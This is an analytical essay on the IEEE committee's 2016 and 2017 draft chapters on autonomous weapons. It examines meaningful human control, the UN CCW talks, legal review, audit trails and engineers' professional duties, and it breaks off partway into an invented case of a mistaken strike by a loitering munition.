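# The IEEE chapter "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems" (2016–2017) and what became of it

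## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the IEEE committee, to 2017

"Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems" is a chapter on the professional ethics of building weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A committee of volunteers wrote it for *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on the ethics of artificial intelligence from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE is the world's largest technical professional society, with more than 400,000 members. Drafts of the chapter appeared for public comment in December 2016 and December 2017, but the report's First Edition (2019) omitted it. The committee wanted engineers to keep these weapons under meaningful human control, make the weapons' actions traceable, and extend professional codes to cover what members build.

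The 2017 draft took its definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS) from the International Committee of the Red Cross: a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target and attacking it are the weapon's critical functions. A weapon may fly itself and still fall outside the definition, so long as a person performs those two. Britain's armed Reaper drones fall outside it, because the crew commands every release. Some older weapons come much closer. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles fire on their own sensor readings, and the crew's control lies in knowing what sets the sensors off and in choosing where and for how long to leave the system running. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British campaign group, the writers warned that human control could slip away by degrees through weapons of this kind. (The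 group shares its name with the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons.)

Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, distinguished a person "in the loop", who makes the decision, from a person "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can override it. He doubted that the supervisor would always be able to override it in practice. A machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor cannot practically access, which would leave the supervisor effectively out of the loop.

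Diplomats and campaigners began this argument, and the law they argued over binds states and commanders. Engineers matter to it because a commander can foresee what a weapon will do only if its makers built it to behave predictably and explained where it will not. Heyns also wanted to reach engineers early because nobody knows a technology's risks well before it exists, but by the time it does, the people with a stake in it may be strong enough to block control. Alongside his proposals to governments, he asked developers of robotic systems to write codes of conduct for such weapons or strengthen the ones they had. Among technologists, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics came out against "killer robots" in 2014. A year later, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, by the count in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016), signed an open letter warning of a military AI arms race.

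### The UN talks, 2013 to 2017

Heyns submitted his report on 9 April 2013. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until governments had agreed an international framework. But he found it foreseeable that the weapons could comply with the law in some circumstances, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy them. Two weeks later a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched a campaign in London to ban the weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. On 30 May states debated the report at the Human Rights Council, which was the first time they had discussed fully autonomous weapons in any international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

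In November 2013 the subject moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Informal meetings of experts followed in Geneva in 2014, in 2015 and on 11–15 April 2016. Their chairs reported under their own responsibility, so the reports committed no government. The mandate for the third meeting, which the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015) published, went a little further by letting the experts recommend more work to the 2016 review conference if they agreed by consensus.

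The review conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016. On its last day, states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and then submit a report. In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 89 nations behind the decision and noted that earlier expert groups had led to negotiations on new protocols. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* was less optimistic, saying that governments were willing to keep talking for another year but that regulation remained unlikely.

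The first year gave more support to the less hopeful reading. States had planned one session for April 2017, or for August if funding was not in place by 1 March, and another for November. Only the November session took place. It was the group's first meeting and ran from 13 to 17 November, five of the planned ten days (UN Geneva, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet*, 2017). Interest was still high, and Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, counted 86 countries in attendance. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons, and that states remain responsible for deploying them. Both points restate existing law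 and give designers no guidance on how much control a person must keep.

Both IEEE drafts came out close to key events in the UN talks. The Initiative issued the first on 13 December 2016, the second day of the review conference and three days before the decision to create the GGE. The second came out the month after the GGE's first session. The timing was probably a coincidence, since IEEE had its own schedule, with comments due by 6 March 2017, a meeting in Austin in June and a new version in the autumn. But the two processes did involve some of the same people and, more importantly, used the same phrase.

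### Human control and human judgment

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 in response to an inconsistency in British policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on its own sensors. The ministry thought the second aircraft would be lawful if its control system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. Those principles include distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

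Article 36 replied that proportionality has no fixed threshold that a programmer could find, and that legal rules draw their force from people who could break them and choose to comply. It also argued that a bare promise of human control would rule out almost nothing, because nobody expected to field a weapon without a person setting some parameters of its mission. The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a human operator would have to start the attack by a positive act; and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.

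People soon dropped the last three words of the phrase. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that by 2014 people were applying it to whole weapon systems, to critical functions, or to individual attacks. These are different demands. A navy may control a missile-defence gun as a system, by switching it on and off, without anyone judging each engagement. In the summary of its 2016 draft, the IEEE committee used the broadest form, control "of weapons systems".

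The fullest account of meaningful human control from this period is Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates at the April 2016 meeting. Heather Roff was then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University. Roff and Moyes started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, does not exercise substantive control. They then proposed four elements of meaningful human control.

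- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully, and an operator should be able to find out what goals and reasoning lay behind its actions.
- The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
- A person must start the process while the information is still current, and there must be a capacity for timely intervention.
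- Identifiable people must be accountable to a certain standard, as must the organisations that produce the system.

Much of the first element is engineers' work, and a good part of the second depends on it. Roff and Moyes therefore spread control over three stages: design, procurement and training before a war; the conduct of attacks during it; and accountability afterwards. They cited the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s as evidence that scientists can restrain their own field. But they did not expect weapons designers to practise "responsible innovation" unless someone outside the laboratory first required it.

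Roff and Moyes proposed a firm rule for the middle stage. The law obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, and they inferred that a human being must exercise legal judgment on each attack, at the tactical level. An AWS may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person at that level orders it to; an order from a general or a minister does not suffice. They acknowledged as a weakness that nobody has settled where one attack ends. If a machine can strike scattered objects of a single type over many hours, its owners may be tempted to call the whole operation one attack, and the rule then requires very little. The third element is also vague, since "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention might come from another machine. Roff and Moyes left the sufficient level of each element to political negotiation, so an engineer could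 learn from them which properties to build for, but not how much of each was enough.

The United States had its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment, and the Department kept the wording when it reissued the directive in 2023. Under the 2012 text, the Department could develop and field lethal autonomous weapons only after set procedures and approval at specified levels. Heyns commended this as a form of moratorium, but it was a weak one because the Department could lift it by following its own procedure.

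How far the two formulas differ is disputed. Roff gave delegates a paper comparing them at the December 2016 review conference, the same month as the first IEEE draft. In 2024, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argued that they amount to the same thing. In her view, both place the legal duties on people rather than on weapons, and meaningful human control always meant the rules and processes by which people govern the use of force, not a hand on the trigger. She also recalled that Moyes privately called his phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Her argument works well for the question of who bears the duties, but less well for the rule in her 2016 paper with Moyes that a person must judge each attack, because "appropriate levels" doesn't require a separate judgment for each one. A department could find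 it appropriate for a commander to judge once, when launching a system that then makes several attacks, which Roff and Moyes had ruled out.

### The IEEE Global Initiative and its weapons committee

IEEE formally set up its Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems in April 2016, under the roboticist Raja Chatila. By December it had more than a hundred experts, most of them, it acknowledged, from North America and Europe. They worked in committees on subjects from personal data to superintelligence, and eight committees each wrote a section of the first draft. Each section consists of "issues", with a short background, one or more candidate recommendations and further reading for each issue. The Initiative chose the word "candidate" so that nobody would take the proposals as final. Outsiders could comment by e-mail, and the committees would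 consider the published comments for the next version.

The organisers hoped some of this material would become formal IEEE standards, which go through a separate and stricter process. Three standards projects, none specific to weapons, were already under way when the first draft appeared: P7000 on handling ethical concerns during design, P7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7002 on data privacy.

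IEEE described the text as "not a position, or policy statement, or formal report", and also said it was not a code of ethics or an IEEE standard. The views are those of the individuals who wrote each section and do not represent IEEE or their employers. A committee might not have reached consensus, and being listed does not imply endorsement. Some IEEE volunteers therefore proposed human control of weapons for discussion in 2016, and it is wrong to write that "IEEE called for" it.

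Richard Mallah chaired the weapons committee in 2016. He directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 open letter and funded the work of Roff and Moyes. Roff was one of the eight other members. Two more, Peter Asaro of The New School and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, had helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that belonged, like Article 36, to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ryan Gariepy was co-founder and chief technology officer of Clearpath. The rest were the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, and Catherine Tessier of ONERA, the French state aerospace laboratory, which does defence research. The First Edition of 2019 listed Asaro as chair.

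Five of the nine had ties to organisations that had publicly opposed autonomous weapons, and the list includes no serving officer, defence ministry official or arms manufacturer. Heyns had cited Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech for the view that such weapons might make war more humane. Arkin sat on the Initiative's executive committee and two of its other committees, but not on this one.

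## The 2016 draft: human control and the duties of engineers

The IEEE committee's first draft is twelve pages long and raises eleven issues, from confused definitions to missing test standards. How much its advice requires of engineers depends on what the committee meant by autonomy, which it explained well, and by control, which it never defined.

### Autonomy, function by function

Some governments reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that nobody has built. Britain's definition requires a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction", and France's describes weapons that "do not currently exist". In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions and objected to ones like these because a ban based on them would not cover the weapons that states are developing.

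The IEEE committee set a much lower threshold for autonomy. It took autonomy to mean handing decisions over to a machine, and thought a chess program was autonomous enough for the debate, because the programmer has not worked out the right move for every position and would often choose a different move from the program's.

The committee judged autonomy function by function, since people can hand over one decision and keep another. A weapon might search for targets by itself but leave a person to choose which to attack, or the other way round. It might or might not have authority to fire when its program determines that it is under attack. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American project that divides the work in this way. One operator supervises a group of drones and draws a box on the map. The drones search the box and suggest what each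 target is, and the operator confirms the target and then approves the plan of attack. On Aegis, a US Navy air defence system, commanders can choose a different degree of autonomy for each kind of threat. In 2018 the GGE also noted that the functions of a single weapon could differ in autonomy, as Taddeo and Blanchard record.

An engineer can write a specification that states who decides at each step and which later decisions stay with a person. The committee thought the harm from delegation depended largely on those later decisions, because an operator can still use them to prevent a bad outcome.

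A person's decision can also become outdated. The committee considered a weapon that needs its operator's permission to fire, and asked how long the operator could take to respond before the situation had changed too much for the permission to count. It thought a delay of less than a second would usually be acceptable, but left open whether a delay of several minutes would be. A target vehicle moving at 15 metres a second, for example, travels 30 metres in 2 seconds and is probably still on the same stretch of road. In 4 minutes it travels 3.6 kilometres and may be next to a school.

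The operator could look at the scene again before the weapon fires, but the committee worried that this would add mental work at the worst moment. Or the weapon could assess whether things had changed enough to withdraw its request, which gives a decision back to the machine. A machine that can only cancel an attack is less worrying than one that can start one, but whenever it does not cancel, it has in effect treated the earlier permission as still valid.

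The committee also asked whether a clearance should let a weapon pursue a target indefinitely or should limit time or ammunition. It proposed no figures, and recommended that militaries, humanitarian organisations and others work out good practice at a joint workshop. A single time limit would not have worked, because four minutes may not matter for a radar station in the desert, but on a busy street someone can walk into the blast within two seconds. A usable clearance would have to specify a place and some conditions as well as a time.

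### The control rules and missile defence

The committee set out its rules on control under two of the eleven issues, one on geopolitical danger and one on the loss of human oversight.

- A person must have meaningful control over individual attacks.
- Nobody should design an autonomous weapon to attack people. A weapon meant for use against people must be semi-autonomous, so that an operator keeps the critical functions, for instance through a hardware interlock that physically blocks firing.
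- "Preventive self-defense" cannot justify an autonomous weapon that attacks people on a prediction of what they will do.
- To deploy a semi-autonomous weapon, or an autonomous one that defends against objects, a commander must be "present and situationally aware" as events unfold on the ground.

These rules leave room for machines that shoot down missiles, and the draft names several: Phalanx, the gun that defends many warships; C-RAM, which intercepts rockets and mortar shells on land; Germany's Mantis; and Israel's Iron Dome. The committee conceded that these systems act within seconds. Once they are running, an operator can do little to supervise them meaningfully beyond deciding when to switch them off. Such limited supervision is hard to reconcile with control over individual attacks. It also conflicts with another sentence in the draft, which lists self-defence among the functions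 where autonomy does harm and asks designers to require human involvement.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems. Several of the short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper naval gun, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. In automatic mode the operator has only a "time-restricted veto". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the UK Parliament that Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Bode and Watts argued that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong. They must also understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it, though six seconds leaves little time to do so.

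A defender of these weapons can answer that the crew exercises control earlier, when it sets the system up. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made this argument in 2020. It thought Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed acceptable because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions and not people, and let a human override them. This defence is reasonable, but it concerns control over the use of a system, while the committee's rule concerns individual attacks. The committee needed to say that shooting down missiles is an exception to that rule and explain why, but it did neither.

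Any such exception would need limits, because some objects have people in them. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The word "present" does not help much either. Taken literally, it would stop a crew from operating an armed Reaper from another continent, although the Reaper is semi-autonomous and so the kind of weapon the committee preferred. If a video link counts as presence, the word adds nothing to "situationally aware". A commander can also be present and still be wrong. In July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, had about four minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz. His crew gave him false readings,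 including that the aircraft was descending. He shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain of a nearby frigate had the same radar data but did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

The committee could at least rely on the way armed forces were using most of these weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally aimed them at missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The ICRC warned that states are now loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target. Harpy, an older weapon that loiters over an area and destroys any radar it detects, was already hard to fit within the 2016 rules. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-type weapons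 beside Phalanx among systems that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Harpy's target is an object, but the attack need not be defensive, and a radar may have a crew.

### What would count as control

The committee listed things that help people keep control, such as good information and a chance to intervene. It treated "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as if they set the same boundary. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing definition by adapting a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their own actions. They arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

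The condition they called "tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the system has to detect the children and hold fire, and do so reliably when circumstances vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training photographs. The classifier seemed to work perfectly, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

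"Tracing" requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone is acting in good faith, because no single person meets both conditions.

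This theory fits missile defence better than the 2016 rules do. A gun that fires only at fast incoming objects, in waters clear of other traffic, might track its crew's reasons well enough even though nobody approves each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, so they rejected the view of Asaro, a member of the IEEE committee, that a person must decide close in time to each attack. But they also disagreed with Roorda, who thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. A commander following those procedures would have to judge, among other things, how robust the software was, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether it could comply with the law in that place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could do this without much better training.

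Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not specify whose reasons the system must track or how reliably, and these are the points on which an engineer most needs help from their theory. They also accepted that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. Their conditions help to identify who is responsible, but other rules determine whether the attack is lawful.

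Davidovic questioned whether human control is always worth having. She argued that if a weapon works better without a person approving each shot, safety cannot justify requiring that approval. She saw no moral difference between choosing a single target and specifying a class of targets if the evidence is equally good. She also argued that some control is an illusion. When operators distrust a system during testing, its developers change the display or the training until the operators accept the system's correct answers. An operator's approval may therefore show only that the developers did this well.

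Her argument about safety depends on weapons performing better on their own, and she said that if they did not, a person should stay in the loop. Some opponents would reject the argument even if the weapons did perform better. Taddeo and Blanchard set out the objection that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person it kills, however accurate the machine is. The point about illusory control is harder for the committee to answer, because a hardware interlock guarantees only that somebody presses a button, and the committee had no test for whether that person had really made a decision.

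### Escalation and proliferation

The committee also feared that autonomous weapons would harm relations between states. Supporters value these weapons because they decide faster than people, but the committee's best argument was that when both sides have them, a clash can escalate before any commander understands it. The committee compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and recover within minutes. The comparison shows that programs can interact to produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is a weaker guide to how fast a war would spread, because missile batteries can't match the thousands of actions a trading program can take each second.

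The draft also argued that when every weapon needs a human operator, an army can launch only as many weapons as it has operators. Autonomy removes that limit, and the committee warned of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Autonomy also removes soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Taddeo and Blanchard cite scholars who argue that leaders might start wars more readily if they no longer had to overcome objections from their troops or the public.

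Other claims in this part of the draft are only assertions. The committee wrote that the weapons would give attackers the same advantage they have in cyberwarfare, and that competition would remove people from decisions entirely. It predicted that the weapons would become common among militias, companies and rebel groups, and imagined a warlord using them to pick out members of another tribe by their Facebook interests, DNA, phones or looks. Some of this may well happen, but the committee gave no evidence about what such weapons would cost or how these groups would get them.

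The 2016 draft suggested slowing escalation by limiting a weapon's ammunition or the number of machines in a group, giving adversaries ways to communicate, and building in "circuit breakers". An engineer can build a small magazine, and an inspector can check it. Circuit breakers are harder to transfer from finance to war because a stock exchange can halt all trading at once, while warring sides would have to trust each other to stop.

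To limit proliferation, the committee proposed a duty to know one's customer and to design weapons that resist tampering. It wanted research on cryptographic authorisation, which could make a weapon unusable without the right people's approval. It also asked researchers to consider foreseeable misuse and the consequences of publishing their work. Checking customers helps at the point of sale, but much less once someone resells the weapon or copies its software. The duty to know one's customer is also somewhat at odds with the committee's control rules. If nobody should build autonomous weapons to attack people, those weapons have no proper customer, so the duty can apply only to components and permitted weapons.

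Someone working in national defence could object that restraint is dangerous when the other side shows none. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that the speed of modern threats left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence, in remarks that Bode and Watts quote. The committee's exception for defence against objects meets part of this objection. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* gives a broader reply, that decades of automating for speed have made the country less resilient. But the article assumes this from the start, and it offers little help to a crew with a missile seconds away.

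### Professional codes and what members build

Professional codes govern how engineers behave. The IEEE committee complained that they seldom cover what engineers make in much detail, so a member could follow every rule on personal conduct and still help build something dangerous. It called this a loophole and considered autonomous weapons the most important example. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the committee did not quote a code or describe a case in which one had failed.

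*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, later provided better evidence. It examines the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot incidents of 2003, the USS McCain collision of 2017 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. It argues that in each case, choices by defence contractors and senior procurement officials helped make an accident more likely and left users with systems that made them likely to fail. If so, rules that cover only the operator's conduct miss part of the cause. A code for engineers would also miss part of it, because it would not bind procurement officials.

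The committee proposed extending codes to cover members' choices to create, or help create, technologies "deemed threatening to humanity". It wanted what members build to reflect the same values they must uphold under the code. A member with concerns about a project would then have an established way to raise them. The committee also wanted professional societies to provide somewhere for members to ask whether their work breaks humanitarian or human rights law, which is a modest and practical idea. The main proposal has a large gap, because the committee did not say who would decide which technologies are threatening. Engineers at a defence company and members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would list very different technologies. The 2017 draft kept the proposal and widened its summary to call for codes that address the development of autonomous systems in general as well as those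 intended to cause harm.

The 2016 draft also gives individual engineers a duty to take all reasonable measures to learn who is funding their work, what it is for and how others could foreseeably misuse it. They should then judge for themselves whether their contribution will help to bring about autonomous weapons. If they knowingly contribute to a semi-autonomous weapon, in which the machine assists a human decision, this "may act as a justification". The committee was right to say only "may", because software that recognises a tank for a human gunner can also do so for a weapon with no gunner. The justification no longer holds if the human is removed.

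Dual use makes the duty harder still. Much of what goes into such a weapon, including cameras, navigation and image recognition, has civilian uses, and the engineer who writes the code may never meet the eventual buyer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that Elon Musk and 116 heads of technology companies drew attention to this problem in August 2017. The committee addresses it with the words "reasonable" and "foreseeable". The duty works best for people close to a particular weapon. An engineer funded by a weapons programme has plenty to ask about, while the author of a general-purpose image library can foresee almost any use but prevent very few of them.

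Enforcement is the more serious weakness. In *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington (2017) pointed out that some codes carry penalties, such as disciplinary action or loss of registration, while others offer only guidance. The committee did not say which it wanted. Engineers do not need to belong to IEEE to build weapons, so expulsion would have little effect on many of them, and an employer could hire someone else. The best reply is the committee's own point about recourse, that an engineer who objects to a project has a stronger case with an employer if the objection rests on a written professional duty rather than a personal scruple. That helps engineers who already want to refuse, but it gives a willing engineer little reason to stop.

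## The 2017 draft: legal review, traceability and predictability

The committee's second version of the chapter, published in December 2017, is 18 pages long, up from 12. It still calls for professional societies to extend their codes, but much more of it concerns the law, the records a weapon should keep and how predictably the weapon should behave. IEEE's executive summary, issued with the draft, lists audit trails, trained and clearly identifiable operators, learning systems that can explain their decisions, and autonomous functions that behave as their operators expect. Engineers can test for most of these, but not for "meaningful human control", because the term is undefined.

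### The Red Cross definition and legal review

The committee recommended the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of an AWS as a working basis for engineers' ethical standards. The ICRC has since explained that "without human intervention" means that, once a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't choose the particular target and probably won't know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

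None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated AWS. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) observes that most definitions of autonomous weapons also fit some weapons already accepted as legal, which has plagued the international debate. It also argues that the function matters more than the programming technique. An anti-personnel mine is ethically troubling even without AI, but a robot that learns to recognise obstacles in its path is not necessarily so. The wide definition is an advantage for a code of ethics because an engineer can't escape it by writing simpler software.

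Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The 2017 draft calls for a review whenever an upgrade automates targeting, because a government could otherwise argue that an old drone with new software is not a new weapon. Such an upgrade can be very small. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one might take no more than a software switch.

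According to the ICRC, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the target profile describes only military objectives, whether the sensors detect what the profile requires, whether the software triggers the strike correctly, and whether the strike lands where it should. If each is right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 96 times in 100.

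The proposal has two weaknesses. First, states review their own weapons and need not publish the results, and Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* noted that such assessments take significant technical and financial resources. Second, some upgrades would not trigger the review the committee proposed. For example, retraining the image recognition in a weapon that already picks its own targets automates nothing new, but it may change what the weapon strikes. It would be better to require a review after any change that affects what sets the weapon off.

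The draft also supported a new CCW protocol on meaningful human control, which would bind states where the committee could only advise engineers.

### Police and private security

In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives on a remote-controlled robot meant for bomb disposal. The robot was not an AWS, because a person controlled it throughout. The 2017 draft added a separate issue on police forces and private security companies.

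The law on lethal force is stricter for police than for soldiers in war. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, but police may kill only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life, which depends on what a particular person is doing at that moment. A target profile is badly suited to judging this, because a man holding a gun may be about to fire or about to put it down. Article 36 reviews offer little help, as they cover weapons and methods of warfare, and the ICRC left law enforcement out of its 2026 paper. A company guarding a warehouse is even further removed from the military lawyers and commanders on whom the rest of the chapter relies. Gubrud and Altmann wanted their proposed treaty to cover non-lethal robotic weapons as well, which would matter a great deal for police, who might automate tear gas long before rifles.

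### Changes in wording

Several demands in the 2016 draft became weaker or disappeared.

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Required over "individual attacks"; unethical to build weapons beyond human control for offence or to kill people | No mention of individual attacks; any AWS not reliably under human control is unethical |
| Customers | A duty to know one's customer | No such duty |
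| Verification | A separate issue on missing standards, with a call for a common set of tests | No separate issue |
| Cybersecurity | Higher standards than for other computer-controlled weapons | The same standards as for any other work |
| Audit trails | "guaranteeing accountability" | "to help guarantee accountability and control" |

The new sentence on control is broader and less precise. It covers defensive weapons, which the 2016 judgment on unethical work left out unless their makers expected them to kill people. It also fits missile defence better than a rule about individual attacks did. But the committee no longer specified what the human must control, so a general could satisfy the rule by controlling only the launch.

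In the ICRC's view, every instance in which an AWS selects and engages a target is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is possible only if the area, the time and the types of target are tightly limited. Instead of dropping "individual attacks", the 2017 committee could have written something similar, which would not have required a person to approve each shot.

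The change on cybersecurity is the hardest to defend. The operator of a remotely controlled weapon may notice if tampering has pointed it at the wrong thing, but if someone alters the target profile of an AWS, nobody may be able to notice before it strikes. Dropping the common tests also had a drawback, because each buyer can then decide how much testing is enough. The softer claim about audit trails is an improvement, since no record can guarantee accountability.

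### From markings to audit trails

The 2016 committee feared small weapons that nobody could trace to an owner. It asked for identifying marks on the outside and inside of the weapon and in its software. Investigators can use a serial number on a fragment to identify the manufacturer and the army that bought the weapon. They can't use it to establish who launched the weapon, because armies capture weapons from each other and an attacker can remove the marks or copy someone else's.

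Records made during use have to supply the rest. Users first prove their identity to the system, so that each later command can be traced to a named person. An audit trail then lists what they did and when. Tamper-proof equipment stores the authorisation to fire, and data recorders log what the weapon sensed and did. The operator should also be able to query the weapon in real time about what it is doing and why. Of these measures, this one has the most immediate value because it might prevent a mistake rather than only help to explain it.

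For the tamper-proof storage, both drafts cite Gubrud and Altmann. In their design, the commander and the operator each carry a physical key holding an identity code, and the weapon will not work without the keys. When the operator gives the order to fire, the console saves the data leading up to it, including what was on the screen and perhaps a video of the operator's hands. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, computes a hash of this record, a short code that will no longer match if even one bit of the record is changed. The box stores the hash with the time of the order. A similar box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the console's hash. If the weapon fired before the order's time stamp, the order can't have caused the shot.

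Gubrud and Altmann designed this scheme for a treaty with an international inspectorate. The state would keep the records, and the inspectors would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics. The IEEE committee adopted the scheme, but engineers cannot create the inspectorate it relies on. An army that holds both the record and the hash can alter the record and replace the hash with a new one, so the hash is convincing evidence only if someone outside the army has a copy.

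IEEE's 2016 draft also recommends that the hardware keeping a person in the loop not be physically separate from the hardware that runs the weapon, so that a buyer cannot disconnect it. This is in some tension with the glass box, which is easier to inspect if it is separate. A manufacturer could build the human-control hardware into the weapon and keep the recorder separate.

### Who is responsible for what

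The 2017 draft divides responsibility among a series of parties, from the procurer to the operator. For this to work, each party has to do something that the next one depends on.

- The procurer must specify where the weapon will operate, against what, and how reliably. If the contract omits decoys, the contractor has little reason to test for them.
- The contractor must build to that specification and disclose the limits it finds.
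- The acceptance body must check the contractor's claims before the weapon enters service. The US directive on autonomy, which Scharre (2023) quotes, requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and realistic testing.
- The commander must judge whether the situation resembles the one in which the weapon was shown to work.
- The operator must understand the weapon's state and surroundings, and use whatever means of intervention it offers.

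Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard for the commander and the operator. A commander must hold fire when they lack the information to apply the law, and may not rely on the machine's own target recognition. An operator must refuse a system that doesn't give them positive control over each target. Neither may use the system's technical limits as an excuse. Gubrud and Altmann were drafting rules for a ban with a narrow exception for missile defence, and an operator would have to refuse almost any other AWS. The IEEE committee allowed more weapons, so it had to rely more on the procurer, the contractor and the acceptance body.

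### A mistaken strike

An invented case shows how much the records cover. A brigade has a loitering munition that finds and attacks one type of mobile radar. At 14:05 the commander authorises it to search a square ten kilometres across for 40 minutes, and the operator launches it. At 14:31 it dives into a water-pumping station and kills four workers. The enemy had placed a transmitter on the station's roof to imitate the radar's signal.

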